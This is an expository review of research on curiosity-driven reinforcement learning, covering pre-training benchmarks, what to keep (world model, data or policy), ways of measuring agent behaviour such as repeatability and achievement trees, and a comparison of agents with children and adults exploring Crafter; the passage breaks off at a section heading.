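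When the task begins, the agent keeps the weights of its networks, including the policy, but loses the data it collected while exploring. Its score is a percentage of the score an agent achieves with 2 million steps of training on the task itself.

Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods, running each with ten seeds. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. When agents observed the exact positions and speeds of the robot's parts, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pre-training. Pre-training helped more clearly when agents learned from images, which suggests that it helped partly by teaching them to interpret images.

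More exploration did not reliably help either. In nine of 18 curves plotting later score against the amount of pre-training, the score stayed level or fell. The researchers thought this might be the biggest drawback of the methods they tested, and suspected that the way an agent adapts to the task might be partly responsible.

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) got much better results on the same 12 tasks by giving the agent a world model. The table shows average scores for agents that learned from images.

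| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| No world model, no pre-training | 18% |
| World model, no pre-training | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Ensemble disagreement, with world model | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' full method | 94% |

With a world model, all the main kinds of intrinsic reward led to better scores as pre-training continued. The full method also used a different curiosity reward, planned ahead with the world model and chose which networks to keep according to the task. Rajeswar and colleagues point out that the benchmark is easy for a world model because the robot and its surroundings are almost the same in pre-training as in the task.

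### Twenty-four rewards with a common world model

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues published a comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards using the agent DreamerV3. They classed nine rewards as curiosity, four as state entropy and 11 as competency, which includes empowerment and skill discovery. The agents explored each of 25 simulated control tasks for 1 million steps, observing the robot's joints, and *Craftax* for 5 million steps, observing images.

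The researchers first tested what an agent could do without practice directed at the task. While it explored, a separate network learned to predict the task reward, but this network could not influence the exploration or the world model. Another policy then learned the task *in imagination*, by practising on sequences generated by the world model. The agent still needed reward labels for what it had seen, so the test does not quite show readiness for a completely unknown task.

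Curiosity was the strongest family of rewards in both the control tasks and *Craftax*. In the control tasks, many of the rewards led to policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task. In *Craftax*, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy and competency rewards beat random exploration in the control tasks but not in *Craftax*. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the game's structure, since making a stone pickaxe requires a long series of earlier achievements.

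Keller and colleagues next let the agents practise the task. They kept the world model and the stored experience but reset the policy to random weights. After 500,000 steps in *Craftax*, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had not explored. The agent without exploration needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

That saving excludes the 5 million steps of exploration, so exploring first used more steps than it saved on this one task. If the same world model gave an equal advantage on other tasks, exploring first would take fewer steps in total than separate training from the second task onwards (6 million for two tasks, compared with 6.2 million). Exploration is therefore more worthwhile when an agent will face several tasks, or when steps without a task reward are easy to collect.

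More practice in imagination did not always help. The researchers compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates of the policy in the world model before the agent began practising the task. For a walking robot seen through a camera, more updates improved both initial performance and later progress. In *Craftax*, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved initial performance but made later learning worse. Going to 500,000 brought no further initial benefit and made later learning much worse.

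Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model predicted familiar situations well but represented the steps towards further progress poorly, so more practice inside it committed the policy to what the model already covered. The 500,000-update policy had also been learning alongside the world model throughout exploration, while the 5,000- and 50,000-update policies started afresh after exploration ended. Its poor results may therefore partly reflect this different history. That difference cannot explain the drop in performance between the other two policies.

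These results are more encouraging than those of the 2021 benchmark, but Keller and colleagues kept the data and a world model and discarded the policy, while Laskin and colleagues kept the policy and discarded the data. The weak 2021 results are therefore better evidence about one way of reusing curious experience than about the value of that experience. Skill-based methods did worse than the others in both studies.

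Exploration that prepares an agent well for some tasks may not prepare it for others in the same environment. Keller and colleagues tested agents in a simulated kitchen, where random network distillation (RND) led to a 100% success rate on the microwave task. None of the 24 rewards tested prepared an agent to open a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, with a success rate of 20%.

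### Policy, world model or data?

Rajeswar and colleagues tested which parts of an agent are worth keeping. Keeping the world model gave the largest improvement. Keeping the network that estimates future reward made results consistently worse, because it had learned to estimate intrinsic reward and the task used a different reward. Keeping the policy helped the four-legged robot a lot and the two-legged one a little, but it worsened results for the arm, which earned reward only at a particular place. A habit of moving far from the start helps a robot learn to run, but it may carry an arm past its target.

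A policy can also lose useful behaviour after the task begins. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot four jobs to do in order: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. Its policy could already do the last two. While the policy was learning to hammer, it never reached the later jobs, and the changes to its network made it forget them. It learned no faster than a policy trained from scratch.

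The researchers prevented this by storing a sample of situations from the earlier training, along with what the old policy would have done in each. During the new training, they penalised the policy for departing from those actions. The robot then completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Its earlier training had used task rewards, so this did not test curiosity, but an agent that moves from curiosity to a task faces the same risk, because its early practice on the task may not include the situations where its old behaviour would be useful.

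Policies do carry over when the new task calls for the same kind of exploration. Pathak and colleagues' *Super Mario Bros.* agent made progress on a new level without further training, but continued training with curiosity made it worse. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a policy that learned to look around a scene to reduce uncertainty about unseen parts, and that also worked for tasks unknown during its training.

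The collected data can be useful without either of the other two. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) let agents explore without a task, then labelled each recorded step with the reward it would have earned in a later task. For example, a step in which an arm raises a cube might earn 1 for a lifting task and 0 for a pushing task. A new policy then learned from the recorded data alone. Ordinary learning algorithms matched or outperformed algorithms designed for learning from recordings.

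The evidence therefore favours keeping the world model and the data over the policy. Keller and colleagues kept both, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributed. Data are more flexible, because an engineer can use them to train a new world model or policy, but they take up space and old experience may be lost. In the *Craftax* runs, the store had a capacity of 500,000 and the agent took 5 million steps, so much of its early experience was probably gone by the end. A world model takes up less space, but it can be wrong about situations the agent rarely met.

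Neither of them preserves the behaviour itself. A robot arm that keeps its world model may quickly learn to lift a cube again when a task rewards it, but it has no particular tendency to lift the cube without that reward. For the behaviour to last, something such as a snapshot, an archive or a penalty for departing from old actions has to protect the policy that produces it.

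## How is a change in behaviour measured, and when is it a trait?

Groth and colleagues measured how long their robot arm kept a cube in the air, but they only observed its cube balancing and did not measure it. What researchers choose to record affects which behaviours seem to appear, last or vanish. To say that an arm *tends* to lift cubes, researchers need repeated measurements of several arms, in more than one situation.

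### Task scores

The task score is the easiest measure to record, since most games already compute one. When the agents never receive the points, as in Burda and colleagues' 54 environments, the score shows whether exploration happened to lead to success at one task. It can also rise while exploration gets worse, as it did in *Bank Heist*.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared scores with other measures of behaviour. They recorded about two billion steps of play in three Atari games and *Minecraft*. Some agents learned from the score, some from curiosity and some from both, while one control acted at random and another did nothing. Across 26 combinations of agent and game, the score correlated at 0.67 with the overlap between the screens an agent saw and those human players saw. The score therefore accounted for only about 45% of the variation in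 overlap (0.67 squared). It correlated less strongly, at 0.54, with the variety of screens an agent saw.

The researchers computed variety, information gain and empowerment from the recordings, even for agents that had never received those rewards. Intrinsic rewards are therefore useful for measuring behaviour, because nobody has to train a new agent for each measure. They are poor measures of agents that trained on them, since a high value may show only that the training worked.

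### Coverage and achievements

Coverage is the number of distinct states an agent reaches, and measuring it requires no task. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) measured it in realistic simulated homes. They used the agent's true position, which the agent could not observe, rounded to 5 centimetres. An agent that moves around within a one-metre square can reach up to 400 distinct positions at that precision, but only about four with rounding to half a metre.

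A coverage count also leaves out what the agent does in each place. In another set of worlds, which contained keys, doors and boxes, Parisi and colleagues counted *unique interactions*, meaning pick-ups, drops and toggles that change the world in a new way. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the same key in the same cell gets a count of two.

In games where one discovery makes another possible, researchers can arrange the discoveries in a tree. Lidayan and colleagues did this for *Crafter* and defined three scores over all of a player's episodes:

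- The *overall score* is the share of all achievements that the player unlocked at least once.
- *Breadth* is also a share of all achievements, but it counts only those up to and including the first level of the tree that the player did not complete.
- *Depth* is the level of the player's deepest achievement, divided by the number of levels.

The table applies these scores to an invented tree with ten achievements on four levels.

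| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (3 achievements) | 3 | 1 |
| Level 2 (3 achievements) | 1 | 1 |
| Level 3 (2 achievements) | 0 | 1 |
| Level 4 (2 achievements) | 0 | 1 |
| Overall score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Breadth | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Depth | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Agents A and B get the same overall score, although A tried everything simple and B followed one line of discoveries to its end. All three scores count an achievement after a single lucky success, so Lidayan and colleagues also measured the average share of achievements completed per episode.

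The main weakness of an achievement tree is that it counts only the behaviours its designer listed. The shelters that SEE's agents built in *Crafter* earn only the separate achievements for placing their parts, so an agent that invented ten kinds of shelter would score no higher than one that built a single kind.

### Distances between agents

Another approach is to measure how much two agents differ, without deciding in advance which behaviours are important. Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and then calculated

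overlap = number of screens both players saw / number of screens either player saw

If one player saw 60 distinct screens, the other saw 80, and 40 were seen by both, their overlap is 40 out of 100 distinct screens, or 0.4. The measure ignores how often each screen appeared, so a screen counts as shared even if one player saw it briefly and the other stayed on it for hours.

Overlap also depends on how much each player has seen. If one player has seen ten times as many distinct screens as the other, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the first saw everything the second did. In the Atari comparison, each agent played for 100 million frames, while the human recordings held about 250,000 per game. An agent that saw few distinct screens would also tend to overlap little with people, so part of the link between variety and human similarity may come from how the researchers measured them.

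*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) compares what players do in the same state. If two agents reach the same junction and one usually turns left while the other usually turns right, they differ in style, even if their coverage is identical. The paper tested whether such a metric could match recordings to the right agent among 20 in each of seven Atari games, using four learning algorithms with five seeds each.

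This kind of comparison requires states that both players visit, so it can't compare two agents that never go to the same places, even though they may differ the most. Simple versions of the metric, which matched raw or shrunken screens, worked much better in Atari than in the paper's other games because Atari screens repeat more often.

### Ethograms

An *ethogram* is a fixed list of behaviours that biologists use to label and count what an animal does. To make one for an artificial agent, researchers watch a sample of recordings and list the behaviours that recur. They define each one precisely enough for someone else to recognise it, then use the list to label all the recordings. An ethogram for a maze robot might include "follows a wall", "crosses open floor", "turns back" and "stands still".

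The labels preserve the order and duration of behaviours, which coverage and overlap do not measure. Researchers can also use them to measure behaviour that would otherwise be reported only as an anecdote. For example, Burda and colleagues could have defined "dancing with skulls" as staying within two steps of an enemy for five seconds with a free way out, then counted how often their agents did it and compared the counts across agents and stages of training.

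A fixed catalogue limits how much diversity researchers can find. With eight entries, the count of different behaviours can't rise above eight, even if the agent keeps producing new ones. *Is this machine playing?* acknowledges this limit in its own catalogue of activities. The problem is greatest for open-ended exploration, where a count that stops rising could mean that the agent has stopped producing new behaviours or that the catalogue has no entries for them. An "other" category helps to tell these apart. If it keeps growing, researchers can extend the catalogue, but they then have to relabel the old recordings.

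The number of behaviours counted also depends on how finely the catalogue divides them. Splitting "moves an object" into "pushes", "lifts" and "throws" can triple an agent's apparent repertoire, so diversity counts are comparable only if they use the same catalogue. Researchers who develop the catalogue by watching only curious agents may leave out behaviours that are common in the controls.

### Human and language-model judges

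Some qualities, such as how playful or purposeful a behaviour looks, are hard to define as a count, but a person or a language model can rate them directly. In *Is this machine playing?*, a language model rated episodes of play from 0 to 100 against examples of human play, and the researchers added up the ratings for each agent. This total depends on the number of episodes as well as their quality, so ten episodes rated 30 score higher (300) than three episodes rated 90 (270).

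Judges' expectations can also bias their ratings. A judge who expects a curious agent to be bold may call its stumble near lava risk-taking, but call the same stumble by another agent a mistake. Researchers can reduce this bias by not telling judges which reward each agent received. If the recordings include an agent's own account of what it is doing, judges may rate the account more than the behaviour, so researchers should check some ratings against the recorded movements.

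### A fair comparison between rewards

Even an accurate measurement cannot show that curiosity caused a behaviour if the agents also differed in other ways. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) came close to a fair comparison by training a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards. Every version had the same body, type of neural network, learning settings and training arenas, and was trained for 50 million decisions. Each decision was a choice among seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming.

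Two kinds of control help to interpret the results. Policies with random weights show what the body and the seven movements produce without learning, and a policy trained to find its way by smell shows what learning an ordinary task produces. If a behaviour appears in either control, curiosity isn't needed to explain it.

The researchers then stopped all learning and tested the policies in a situation that was not part of their training. The fly walked on a ball with its head held still, in darkness and with no smells. For each policy, they made nine recordings of 30 minutes and measured its turning bias:

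turning bias = ln(number of right turns / number of left turns)

A fly that turns right 30 times and left 10 times has a bias of 1.1, and one that turns equally often each way has a bias of 0.

The random controls and the policy trained with Active Pre-Training had an average turning bias close to that of nine real flies, but they did not reproduce the large differences between individual flies. The averages were misleading because a group of strong left-turners and strong right-turners can have the same average as a group with no preferences.

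The measure also gave no usable number for nine of the 20 rewards, because the fly never turned or turned in only one direction. Kutscher and colleagues listed these cases separately and counted them as a mismatch with real flies. Dropping them would have made curiosity look more lifelike than it was.

DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, came closest to matching the spread of biases among the flies. However, its nine recordings used nine different skills, while most of the other rewards had no skills to switch between. To check whether the switching alone explained the spread, Kutscher and colleagues applied the same schedule of skills to an untrained DIAYN network and to a policy trained with contrastive successor features. The biases of both varied much less, so DIAYN's training contributed to the spread.

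The study is weaker as evidence about individual agents. It trained only one policy per reward, so another seed might have given a different result. The nine "individuals" in the DIAYN test were one network given nine different codes. The researchers held each code fixed for the whole recording, which is partly why each bias was steady.

Using the same learning settings for every reward can also be unfair, because the settings may suit some rewards better than others. Tuning the settings separately for each reward, with the same amount of computation for each, reduces this problem, but the agents then differ in their settings as well as their reward.

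### Many seeds, and many moments in training

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes differences between seeds to an agent's starting weights, which it compares to nature, and its later experience, which it compares to nurture. The paper points out that researchers don't judge a species of rat by one animal's run through a maze. It also warns against removing unusual agents from the data, because researchers rarely have prior knowledge that would justify it.

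The timing of a measurement matters as much as the number of agents. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), an earlier study with the same main title, tracked virtual zebrafish during training. With most intrinsic rewards, the fish went through temporary strategies before becoming either always active or always passive. With a reward called 3M-Progress, they learned to alternate between activity and rest within 10 million steps. A researcher who tested the fish only once, early in training, might have mistaken the temporary strategies for lasting traits.

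Researchers can track such changes by saving a copy of each agent at regular intervals and giving every copy the same tests. Kutscher and colleagues analysed only the final version of each policy. Groth and colleagues tested snapshots from throughout training, but only for a single seed.

### What averages over runs hide

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, measured variation within and between trained agents. For each combination of three standard learning algorithms and five Atari games, they trained ten agents with different random seeds. Each agent then played its game 100 times. The agents learned from the game score, so the experiment concerns variation in general, not curiosity.

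In one group, all ten agents had a similar spread of scores. Most of the variation was within each agent, so anyone who watched only a few games per agent might have wrongly concluded that some seeds had produced better players than others.

In *Breakout*, one algorithm's agents had an average score of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures only how precisely the researchers know the average. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games, the individual scores had a standard deviation of about 100. The scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level.

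The average can be a score that agents rarely get. In *Q\*bert*, agents trained with an algorithm called A2C averaged 2,425, which was among their least common scores. Each agent's scores formed two clusters, one on either side of the average. In *Space Invaders*, Clary and colleagues found two clusters when they combined all the agents' scores. Two clusters in combined scores could mean that every agent has good and bad games, or that some agents are good and others are bad. Researchers have to look at each agent's scores separately to find out which is true.

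Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the full distribution of scores for several seeds. This is practical because running a trained agent again takes far less computation than training another one. They also warn against picking the best of many agents and reporting the score it was picked for, since that agent was probably lucky as well as good. Testing it on a fresh set of games gives a fairer estimate.

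*From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and extends its argument. Researchers increasingly use reinforcement learning to explain animal behaviour, but they usually report either the best agent or the average one. Engineers can reasonably treat differences between runs as noise, but a theory of animal behaviour also has to explain differences between individuals, which natural selection depends on.

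The "hot stove effect" can lead agents with the same reward to behave differently. An agent that gets a bad result by chance the first time it tries an option may avoid that option from then on, so it never finds out that the result was unusual. Another agent with a luckier first attempt may come to use the option regularly. An average over the two shows moderate use, which describes neither of them.

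Govoni and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment. They doubt that randomness alone can consistently produce differences as wide as those among animals, and they leave open when a passing difference between agents becomes a lasting one.

If researchers publish results for each seed, others can use the same data both to compare rewards and to look for individual habits.

### Repeatability

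Behavioural ecologists have a standard measure of how consistently individuals differ, called *repeatability*:

R = between-agent variance / (between-agent variance + within-agent variance)

Suppose three agents with the same reward but different seeds take a risky route 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. Their average is 30%, so the between-agent variance is

(20² + 0² + 20²) / 2 = 400

The usual formula divides the sum by the number of agents minus one, which is 2 here. If each agent's rate typically varies by 5 percentage points from one test session to the next, the within-agent variance is 5², or 25, and R is 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94. If the rates vary by 20 points, the within-agent variance is 400 and R is 0.5.

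R ranges from 0 to 1. *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, by Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, explains that R equals the expected correlation between two measurements of the same individual. No fixed value of R makes a tendency a trait, but results from animals provide a guide. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* cites a review of 759 estimates from 114 studies that found an average R of 0.37, so an R of 0.5 would be fairly high for an animal.

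Agents' averages differ partly by chance, so researchers can't calculate R just by comparing them. If three identical agents have rates with a within-agent variance of 400 and each completes four sessions, their averages will still differ, with a variance of about 400/4, or 100. Most researchers account for this chance variation with a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the variance between agents and the variance within them together.

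Short sessions cause the opposite problem. If the three agents have perfectly steady tendencies of 10%, 30% and 50% but choose a route only five times per session, chance alone produces a within-agent variance of about 367, and R is 0.52. With 100 choices per session, chance adds only about 18, and R for the same agents rises to 0.96. Nakagawa and colleagues describe a similar effect in counts of animal behaviour, where the highest R a study can find increases with the amount of observation.

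### What repeatability does not show

R can be low even when each agent behaves consistently, if the agents differ little from one another. If the three agents took the risky route 28%, 30% and 32% of the time, the between-agent variance would be 4. With a within-agent variance of 25, R would be 0.14, although each agent would be as steady as in the example with an R of 0.94. *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to studying individual differences in bats, stresses that repeatability depends on how much the individuals in the sample vary.

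Mixing agents with different rewards can raise R for the same reason. Suppose the variance between rewards is 300, the variance between seeds with the same reward is 100 and the within-agent variance is also 100. Treating all the agents as one population gives an R of 400/500, or 0.8. Removing the differences between rewards gives 100/200, or 0.5. The value of 0.8 is useful for predicting how any agent from the mixed group will behave, but 0.5 is the right value for judging whether agents develop individual habits under the same reward.

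In other AI research, the same statistic is usually called the intraclass correlation and can have a different meaning. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies it to repeated attempts at a set of tasks, comparing tasks instead of agents. A high value there means that the differences in difficulty between tasks are large compared with the variation between attempts. It does not measure whether one agent consistently differs from another.

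### Consistency over time

Repeatability (R) tends to be higher when measurements are close together in time. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management* measured exploration by the distance young cod swam in an open arena. Over short intervals, R was 0.80 in January and 0.56 in March. Over longer intervals, it was 0.48 and 0.36, though the last estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.62.

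Nakagawa and colleagues explain that estimates of consistency from measurements taken close together can be too high, because temporary conditions persist from one measurement to the next. For example, a fish that is hungry in both tests may seem to be a bold individual. Estimating lifelong consistency requires measurements spread across the animal's life.

If researchers stop an artificial agent's learning and test it on Monday and Friday, they are testing the same network twice. A high repeatability (R) then shows that the trained networks differ from one another, but not that the differences would survive more learning. A stricter test compares copies of each agent saved at widely separated points in training. Curious agents may do badly on this test, because their behaviour changes as their curiosity reward fades.

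### Consistency across situations

A trait must also carry over to new situations. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* distinguishes a *situation* (the surrounding conditions) from a *context* (a kind of activity, such as feeding or caring for young). For a maze robot, moving the walls changes the situation, while giving it an opponent to fight changes the context.

Animal studies show that consistency over time doesn't guarantee consistency across conditions. In *Commercial laying hens exhibit long-term consistent individual differences and behavioural syndromes*, the vertical distance hens travelled had a repeatability (R) of 0.66 over time and 0.48 across contexts. In *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, the individual accounted for about 10% of the variation in play and the social situation for about 34%. *Behaviour in captivity predicts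 some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports that result for wild crickets, although their shyness, activity and exploration were all repeatable in the laboratory, with values between 0.25 and 0.32.

R can also vary between situations. If the safe route is short, all three agents may take it nearly every time, and R will be close to zero. If it is long, they may take it 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. Nakagawa and colleagues call a value of R for one set of conditions a *conditional repeatability*. A single overall figure would not show that these agents differ only when the safe route is long.

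A trait test should leave the agent free to choose. If researchers reward an agent for taking a risky route over a safe one, they learn whether it can take the risky route, which is a capability. To find out what it tends to do, they need to offer both routes without rewarding either.

### Curious agents in unfamiliar worlds

Few studies have tested trained curious agents in new environments to see which tendencies they keep. Pathak and colleagues ran their *Super Mario Bros.* policy on new levels without further training, but they measured only how far the agent travelled.

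The most useful test comes from Parisi and colleagues. They trained agents without any task in three small grid worlds and then ran the policies unchanged in ten worlds, seven of them new. Their own method, C-BET, used the reward

1 / (visits to the new state + times this change has occurred)

If an agent reaches a state for the fourth time by opening a door, and has seen that change once, it earns a reward of 1/5, or 0.2. If it reaches another state for the fourth time by an ordinary step that it has seen 96 times, it earns 1/100, or 0.01. The algorithm also resets the counts at random moments so that the reward doesn't fade during long training.

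C-BET's policies interacted with objects and sometimes reached the goal in all ten worlds, including some where the agent had to open boxes to find hidden keys. A policy trained with a simple visit count reached many goals in familiar kinds of world but few in unfamiliar ones, where it mostly interacted with objects. A researcher who recorded only interactions might have thought that its exploration had carried over well.

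Policies trained with random network distillation (RND), plain prediction error or a related reward called RIDE did little better than random ones. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the simple rules of the grid worlds, which the prediction models learned so quickly that the reward ran out before the policies had learned to explore. The poor results may therefore be better evidence about training in an easy world than about whether curiosity can produce lasting tendencies.

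*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) also found that exploration can carry over. It trained some policies to maximise state entropy and others to do well at a task, using 200 levels of each game in the Procgen collection. It then measured how much worse each policy did on new levels:

generalisation gap = (result on training levels − result on new levels) / result on training levels

A policy that earns 100 on the training levels and 80 on new ones has a gap of 20%. Averaged over four seeds, the exploring policies had smaller gaps in every game except *Ninja*. New levels of the same game are a fairly mild change of situation, and a small gap shows that a policy still earns its reward but doesn't show whether it behaves in the same way.

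Other researchers have built tests that would suit a study of traits. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) borrowed one from animal research. An agent explores an empty arena with no task, and after 500,000 steps a magenta ball appears near the centre. The researchers count how often the agent touches it. In a control version, the ball is there from the start, so they can distinguish a response to something new from an interest in balls. The agent keeps learning throughout, so the test measures its reaction to change rather than a fixed habit.

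*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trained agents on Atari games and then tested them, without further learning, on versions with different colours or simpler rules. The paper measured only the scores of task-trained agents, but the same games could test a curious agent's habits. If an agent stays close to enemies in the original game but stops when their colour changes, it is probably responding to certain images and doesn't have a general preference for danger.

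None of these experiments reported the repeatability (R) of individual curious agents. Parisi and colleagues have the kind of data needed for a first estimate. For each reward, they trained seven agents from different random seeds and measured how much of seven new simulated homes each agent covered. Estimating R would show whether the agent that explored most in one home also explored most in the others. The published graphs average the seven agents together.

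## How does agents' exploration compare with that of people and animals?

Researchers compare curious agents with people and animals to measure how efficiently the agents explore, and to test whether an intrinsic reward could explain why an animal explores. Comparing efficiency requires a shared environment and score. Explaining motives is harder, because researchers can't inspect the reward function of a child or a fly, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

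### Children in mazes and people in Atari games

Eliza Kosoy and colleagues put children and reinforcement-learning agents in the same virtual mazes. *Exploring exploration* (2020), an AIhub article about this work, contrasts children with depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backtracks to the next unexplored path. Surprising events don't change how the search proceeds, but a child who has just seen a toy car float in the air will bang it on a table to find out how it works. Rewarding agents for prediction error has a roughly similar effect because it encourages them to revisit surprising events, but it doesn't lead them to test ideas about why those events happened.

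Matusch and colleagues compared their agents with recordings of people playing Atari games. But those games display a score, so the people may have been playing for points. To compare curiosity, researchers would need recordings of people who had no goal.

### Twenty minutes in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues did this in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. They recruited 24 adults on the University of California, Berkeley campus and children at a nearby museum. None had seen *Crafter* before. They watched a short video about the controller, then played for as long as they liked, up to 20 minutes, without being told what to achieve or shown a score. The analysis covers 26 children aged 8 to 12, because younger ones struggled with the basics. To make the game easier to learn, the researchers lengthened the daylight hours and removed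 five advanced actions.

They trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent:

- Active Pre-Training (APT) rewards state entropy, or how evenly an agent spreads its visits.
- NovelD uses random network distillation (RND) to measure novelty, and gives a large reward at the boundary between familiar and new territory.
- The control reward gives 1 point for each achievement the first time it occurs in an episode, and adds or subtracts 0.1 when the agent gains or loses health.

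A fourth group acted at random, and did nothing on 47.5% of steps to match how often people pressed a button.

The researchers scored everyone on overall achievements, breadth, depth, average achievements per episode, and map coverage, which is the average share of each new map that a player visited.

### Who explored furthest

Adults outscored children on everything except breadth. The table shows how the trained agents compared with each group.

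| Agents' reward | Compared with adults | Compared with children |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements | Similar average achievements per episode | More achievements per episode, less map coverage |
| NovelD | Lower on all five scores | Similar, except for less map coverage |
| APT | Lower on all five scores | Lower on everything except breadth |

Random agents did worst on almost every score, so both intrinsic rewards helped. The agents rewarded for achievements show that the training method could produce skilled players, but most of the scores count the same achievements these agents were rewarded for.

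Some of the adults' lead over children comes from playing longer. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. Lidayan and colleagues noted in their 2025 preprint that far more children stopped early, some while making rapid progress. Scores for overall achievements, breadth and depth can only rise with further play. But adults also unlocked more achievements per episode, a rate that does not automatically increase with extra episodes.

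Among the more skilled players, some built on what they had already made, while others collected many unrelated discoveries. Breadth and depth were correlated among children (0.51), mainly because the weakest players scored low on both, but not significantly among adults. Each person played only one session, so the study can't show whether these styles were lasting traits.

### Experience before and during the game

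Each agent took roughly 370 times as many steps as the average adult and 770 times as many as the average child. According to the preprint, the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores.

People had the advantage of prior knowledge. Someone who has never played *Crafter* still knows that trees provide wood and that skeletons are probably dangerous. To narrow the gap, the researchers gave agents a label for the contents of each visible cell. The agents didn't have to learn to recognise a tree from pixels, but they still had to learn that trees provide wood. The researchers also checked whether it mattered that 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played *Minecraft*, the game that inspired *Crafter*. It made little difference, but this check didn't measure the effect of general knowledge of the world.

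Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people explore better than agents because people's intrinsic motivation is more effective. The agents rewarded for achievements give this some support. They started with no more knowledge than the other agents but did better on most scores, so a better reward can close part of the gap. The comparison with people cannot show how much of the rest comes from motivation and how much from knowledge. One way to find out would be to replace the game's familiar pictures with meaningless shapes, so that people would have to discover what each object does.

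### Measuring what people seemed to seek

The researchers also measured how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player achieved. To make this possible, they simplified the game by defining a state as what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any increase in health, food, water or energy. They ignored the surrounding scenery and left out steps that only moved the player.

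For information gain, they used the logarithm of a count, which Matusch and colleagues had found to work about as well as more complex measures. If a player has tried an action in a state N times, the accumulated information is

information = ln(1 + N)

The score for an episode is the increase in this total divided by the number of actions. A player who tries ten different combinations of state and action once each gains ln 2 every time, an average of 0.69 per action, while a player who repeats one combination ten times gains ln 11 in total, an average of 0.24.

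This formula does not measure what an action achieves. A player who tries to craft a sword while facing grass, then water, then sand gains as much information as one who makes three useful tools. That may explain why children matched adults on information gain while making less progress. Lidayan and colleagues think children may have a poorer sense of which actions are likely to work, so they try as many things as adults but succeed at fewer of them.

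Adults achieved more entropy, information gain and empowerment than any group of trained agents. Children had more entropy than the APT agents but less empowerment than the NovelD agents, and were otherwise similar to the agents with intrinsic rewards. The APT agents' entropy may again be low because they pursued variety that the simplified states leave out.

### Three versions of one result

The researchers' conclusions about information gain changed between versions of the study:

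- A 2023 workshop abstract, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration*, reported that human exploration had a significant positive correlation with all three measures.
- The 2025 preprint reported positive correlations for entropy and empowerment, but not for information gain.
- The PNAS article reports that adults' achievement scores correlated with all three. Among children, they correlated with entropy and empowerment, while the article describes the link with information gain as weaker in one place and absent in another.

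The article's main text does not explain the change. The preprint and the article use the same formulas and the same numbers of adults and children, so new participants or a new definition of information gain cannot be the reason. The change may partly come from how the researchers summarised their results. In the preprint, they discuss people as one group and look for measures that correlate consistently, which would rule out a measure that works for adults but not for children.

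The PNAS version is the one to rely on, and it supports a link between information gain and progress only in adults. The evidence for entropy and empowerment is firmer, because both correlate with progress in both age groups and in every version.

### Why entropy levelled off and empowerment kept rising

In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety (entropy) may matter most early on, when there are many new states to find, and that seeking control (empowerment) becomes more useful later. They propose combining the two rewards in that order.

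The formulas could produce much of this pattern even if what a player wants doesn't change. When a player visits states equally often, entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so each extra bit requires twice as many. The study's empowerment score is a sum over every state the player has visited. The table describes an imaginary player who discovers eight states every five minutes, divides the time equally among them, and has one bit of empowerment in each.

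| Minutes played | States discovered | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 15 | 24 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 20 | 32 | 5.0 | 32 |

This player explores in the same way for 20 minutes, yet entropy flattens and empowerment rises in a straight line. The empowerment score also treats the result of an untried action as completely unpredictable, so trying more actions tends to raise it. Measuring the average empowerment per state, instead of the total, would show more clearly whether players moved towards places that offered more control.

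The pattern also does not depend on rewarding agents for control. The researchers did not train any agents on empowerment, because calculating it for such a large game takes a lot of computation, but the agents' empowerment rose anyway. Ji and colleagues' SEE agents have since done well in *Crafter* with an empowerment reward, although they had a thousand times as much training.

### From correlation to motive

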